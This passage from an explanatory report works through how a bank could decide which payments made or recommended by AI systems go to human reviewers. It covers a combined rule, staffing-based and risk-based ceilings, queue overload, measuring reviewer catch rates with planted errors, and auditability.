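| Risk trigger | 120 | $1,440 |
| Listed decisions | 40 | $480 |
| Seven-day limit | 28 | $336 |
| Random sample | 100 | $1,200 |
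| Total | 384 | $4,608 |

The table counts each case once, even if two parts of the rule select it. For payments by AI agents, the bank could apply the whole rule at an automatic checkpoint like SAFR's.

### Ten cases under two rules

The ten invented cases below show which errors the combined rule reaches and which it misses.

| Case | Model's expected loss | AI right or wrong? | $10,000 threshold | Combined rule |
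| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $60,000 to a regular supplier | $6 | Right | Review | Review (ceiling) |
| $30,000 on an invoice with forged bank details | $6 | Wrong | Review | Review (ceiling) |
| $18,000 to a regular supplier | $2 | Right | Review | No review |
| $14,000 theft made to look routine | $14 | Wrong | Review | No review |
| $12,000 to a car dealer | $6 | Right | Review | No review |
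| $900 to a scammer's new account | $45 | Wrong | No review | Review (risk) |
| $9,000 to a scammer, the third in a week | $18 | Wrong | No review | Review (seven-day limit) |
| $5,000 investment that would lock up all of a client's savings | Not scored | Wrong | No review | Review (listed) |
| Freeze on a hacked account holding $2,400 | Not scored | Right | No review | Review (listed) |
| $600 to the wrong account after the AI misreads an invoice | Under $1 | Wrong | No review | 1% chance (sample) |

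The $10,000 threshold sends five cases to review, including two of the six errors. The combined rule sends six, including four of the errors. The dollar amounts at stake in the reviewed errors are nearly equal, at $44,000 under the threshold and $44,900 under the combined rule. In these cases, a bank that cares only about total losses would gain almost nothing from the combined rule, while one that cares about the number of customers affected would strongly prefer it.

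Both results depend on the choice of cases, and real AI systems are wrong far less often than six times in ten. The higher ceiling also leaves the $14,000 theft on the list unreviewed. To review it, the bank would have to lower the ceiling to $14,000, which would add about 135 reviews a day at a daily cost of $1,620. Reviewers who catch 60% of such thefts would save an average of $8,400 per theft, so the change would pay for itself if the bank faced at least one every five days.

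The seven-day limit protects customers less than it appears to in the table, because the bank has already sent the first two payments of $9,000 by the time a reviewer sees the third. She can stop the third and warn the customer, and perhaps recover some of the $18,000 if the bank acts quickly.

### Setting the ceiling from staffing

The bank bases its $25,000 ceiling on how many cases its staff can review. Six reviewers who take six minutes per case could decide 480 cases a day, but working at full capacity they would never clear a backlog, so the bank plans for 80% of that, or 384. The other four parts of the rule account for 288 cases, which leaves 96. The bank then ranks a typical day's payments from largest to smallest and sets the ceiling at the amount of the 96th.

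The bank also has to calculate the ceiling from the risk, or it will repeat U.S. Bank's mistake of setting cut-offs to suit its staffing. Suppose the bank can't rule out an error rate of 0.1% among large payments. The break-even amount is then $12 ÷ (0.6 × 0.001), or $20,000. The bank should therefore review another 38 payments a day, which would take a little over half of another reviewer's time. Those payments are barely worth reviewing, so waiting to hire someone would cost the bank only about $50 a day.

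If an error rate of 0.2% were possible, the break-even amount would be $10,000. The bank would then need four or five more reviewers, and each day without them would cost it about $1,600 more than it saved on reviews. The bank's board should see both ceilings and the cost of the gap between them.

The bank could also copy the EU and tie the AI system's ceiling to its measured error rate. It might allow $25,000 while the rate stays below 0.08%, and go back to $10,000 if the rate reaches 0.2%. This rate would be hard to measure. Payment providers can count most unauthorised card payments because customers report them, but errors by an AI system may go unreported. The bank's quarterly random sample would contain about three errors at the lower rate and eight at the higher one, and chance alone could account for much of that difference.

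### When to index the ceiling

A yearly check is enough for most banks. Each January, the bank would recalculate the break-even amount using current wages, catch rates and error rates, and change the ceiling only if the result had moved by more than 10%. If wages rise by 3% a year and nothing else changes, the result passes that 10% mark in the fourth year. If payment amounts rise at the same pace, the ceiling will by then select about 20% more payments than at the start, or 115 a day instead of 96.

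The bank should publish this method internally before it needs to use it. Otherwise, a manager with a long queue can find a reason to raise the ceiling in any year. The bank should also recalculate immediately if the error rate jumps, because doubling that rate halves the break-even amount, and wage growth would take decades to offset the drop.

### When the queue exceeds capacity

Suppose a wave of fraud doubles the cases flagged by the risk trigger from 120 to 240 a day. The team now receives 504 cases a day but can decide at most 480.

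Two more reviewers would bring utilisation back to about 79%. The bank could borrow them from another department within days if it had already trained them, whereas hiring takes months.

Holding cases works if the fraud wave is short and the law allows a delay. The backlog would grow by about 24 cases a day, reach 120 after five days, and take little more than a day to clear once fraud returned to its usual level. But a bank can't hold an EU instant transfer, and a British bank can't delay a payment just because its review queue is long.

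The bank can also narrow the AI system's authority. The FSB's draft mentions limiting a system to lower-risk uses until concerns about it ease. If 150 of the 240 cases come from an AI agent paying new payees, and the bank stops the agent from making those payments, the team would have 354 cases a day and could keep up. Customers would then have to make the payments themselves or wait. If employees made them instead, the bank would only have shifted work from the review team to those employees.

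Raising the ceiling to $50,000 would be the easiest response and probably the worst. It would remove about 62 reviews a day and bring the team back within its capacity, and the bank could still report that a person had reviewed every payment above the ceiling. But payments worth about $2.1 million a day would no longer be reviewed. If the bank has no better option in an emergency, a named executive should approve the new figure, tell the board, and set a date for restoring the old one.

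### Measuring whether review works

The most direct measure is the share of planted errors that reviewers catch. If one case in 50 contains a planted error, the team sees about 150 of them a month, enough to estimate a catch rate of 60% to within about eight percentage points. Only about 38 of these would be in payments above the ceiling, so the bank would need four months of results to estimate the catch rate for large payments as precisely.

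A bank can judge whether reviewers improve on the AI system's recommendations by checking how many of their overrides later prove right, but the percentage alone can mislead. A cautious reviewer who makes ten overrides and gets nine right scores 90%, while a colleague who makes 40 and gets 28 right scores only 70%. The colleague has still corrected 28 errors and created 12, a net gain of 16, compared with eight for the cautious reviewer. The bank also has to leave out stopped payments whose outcome it never learned, and it shouldn't treat a scam victim's assurance that a payment is genuine as proof.

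The bank needs to look at the time spent on each case as well as the average. An average of six minutes could mean that a reviewer spends about six minutes on every case, or that she spends one minute on each of nine cases and 51 minutes on the tenth. The FSB's draft advises firms to investigate when people consistently approve an agent's recommendations without changes, and to reward the quality of their decisions. Very short reviews of complicated cases are a good place to start such an investigation.

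The expiry rate should be reported separately for each part of the rule. If four of the day's 384 cases expire, the overall rate is 1%, but if all four are payments above the ceiling, more than 4% of the largest payments have gone without review.

The opinion article in The Business Times says the industry still needs evidence on where intervention catches material problems and where it only adds delay. If a bank had this evidence for each part of its rule, it could move reviewers to where they correct the most errors. Large errors are rare, so a year without one wouldn't show that reviews above the dollar ceiling are useless.

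### Can an auditor check a combined rule?

The combined rule is harder to audit than a plain $10,000 threshold because it has five parts, each with settings a bank could adjust in its own favour. A bank might raise the risk cut-off slightly, shorten the seven-day period to five days and remove one decision from the list, and nobody would notice that the number of reviews had fallen by a third. Customers would also find it harder to know in advance whether a payment will be held for review.

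Auditing the parts separately solves much of the problem. The ceiling, the listed decisions and the seven-day limit account for 164 of the 384 daily reviews, and an auditor can check these from ordinary records without seeing the model. She can also check the 100 random cases if the bank keeps the random numbers it used to choose them. She needs the scores, the model version and the input data only for the 120 cases from the risk trigger. The bank should also record which part selected each case and keep a dated log of every change to the settings, so that an auditor can see several small changes together.

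The EU's authentication rules show that this kind of supervision is possible. They combine amounts, fraud rates and a risk score for each payment, and they require providers to document how they calculate fraud rates and to show regulators their methods on request. But large payment firms have specialists for this work. For a lender that makes 40 large loans a year, a risk model and a random sample would cost more to maintain than they could save. Such a lender would do better with a ceiling and a short list of decisions that always go to a person.
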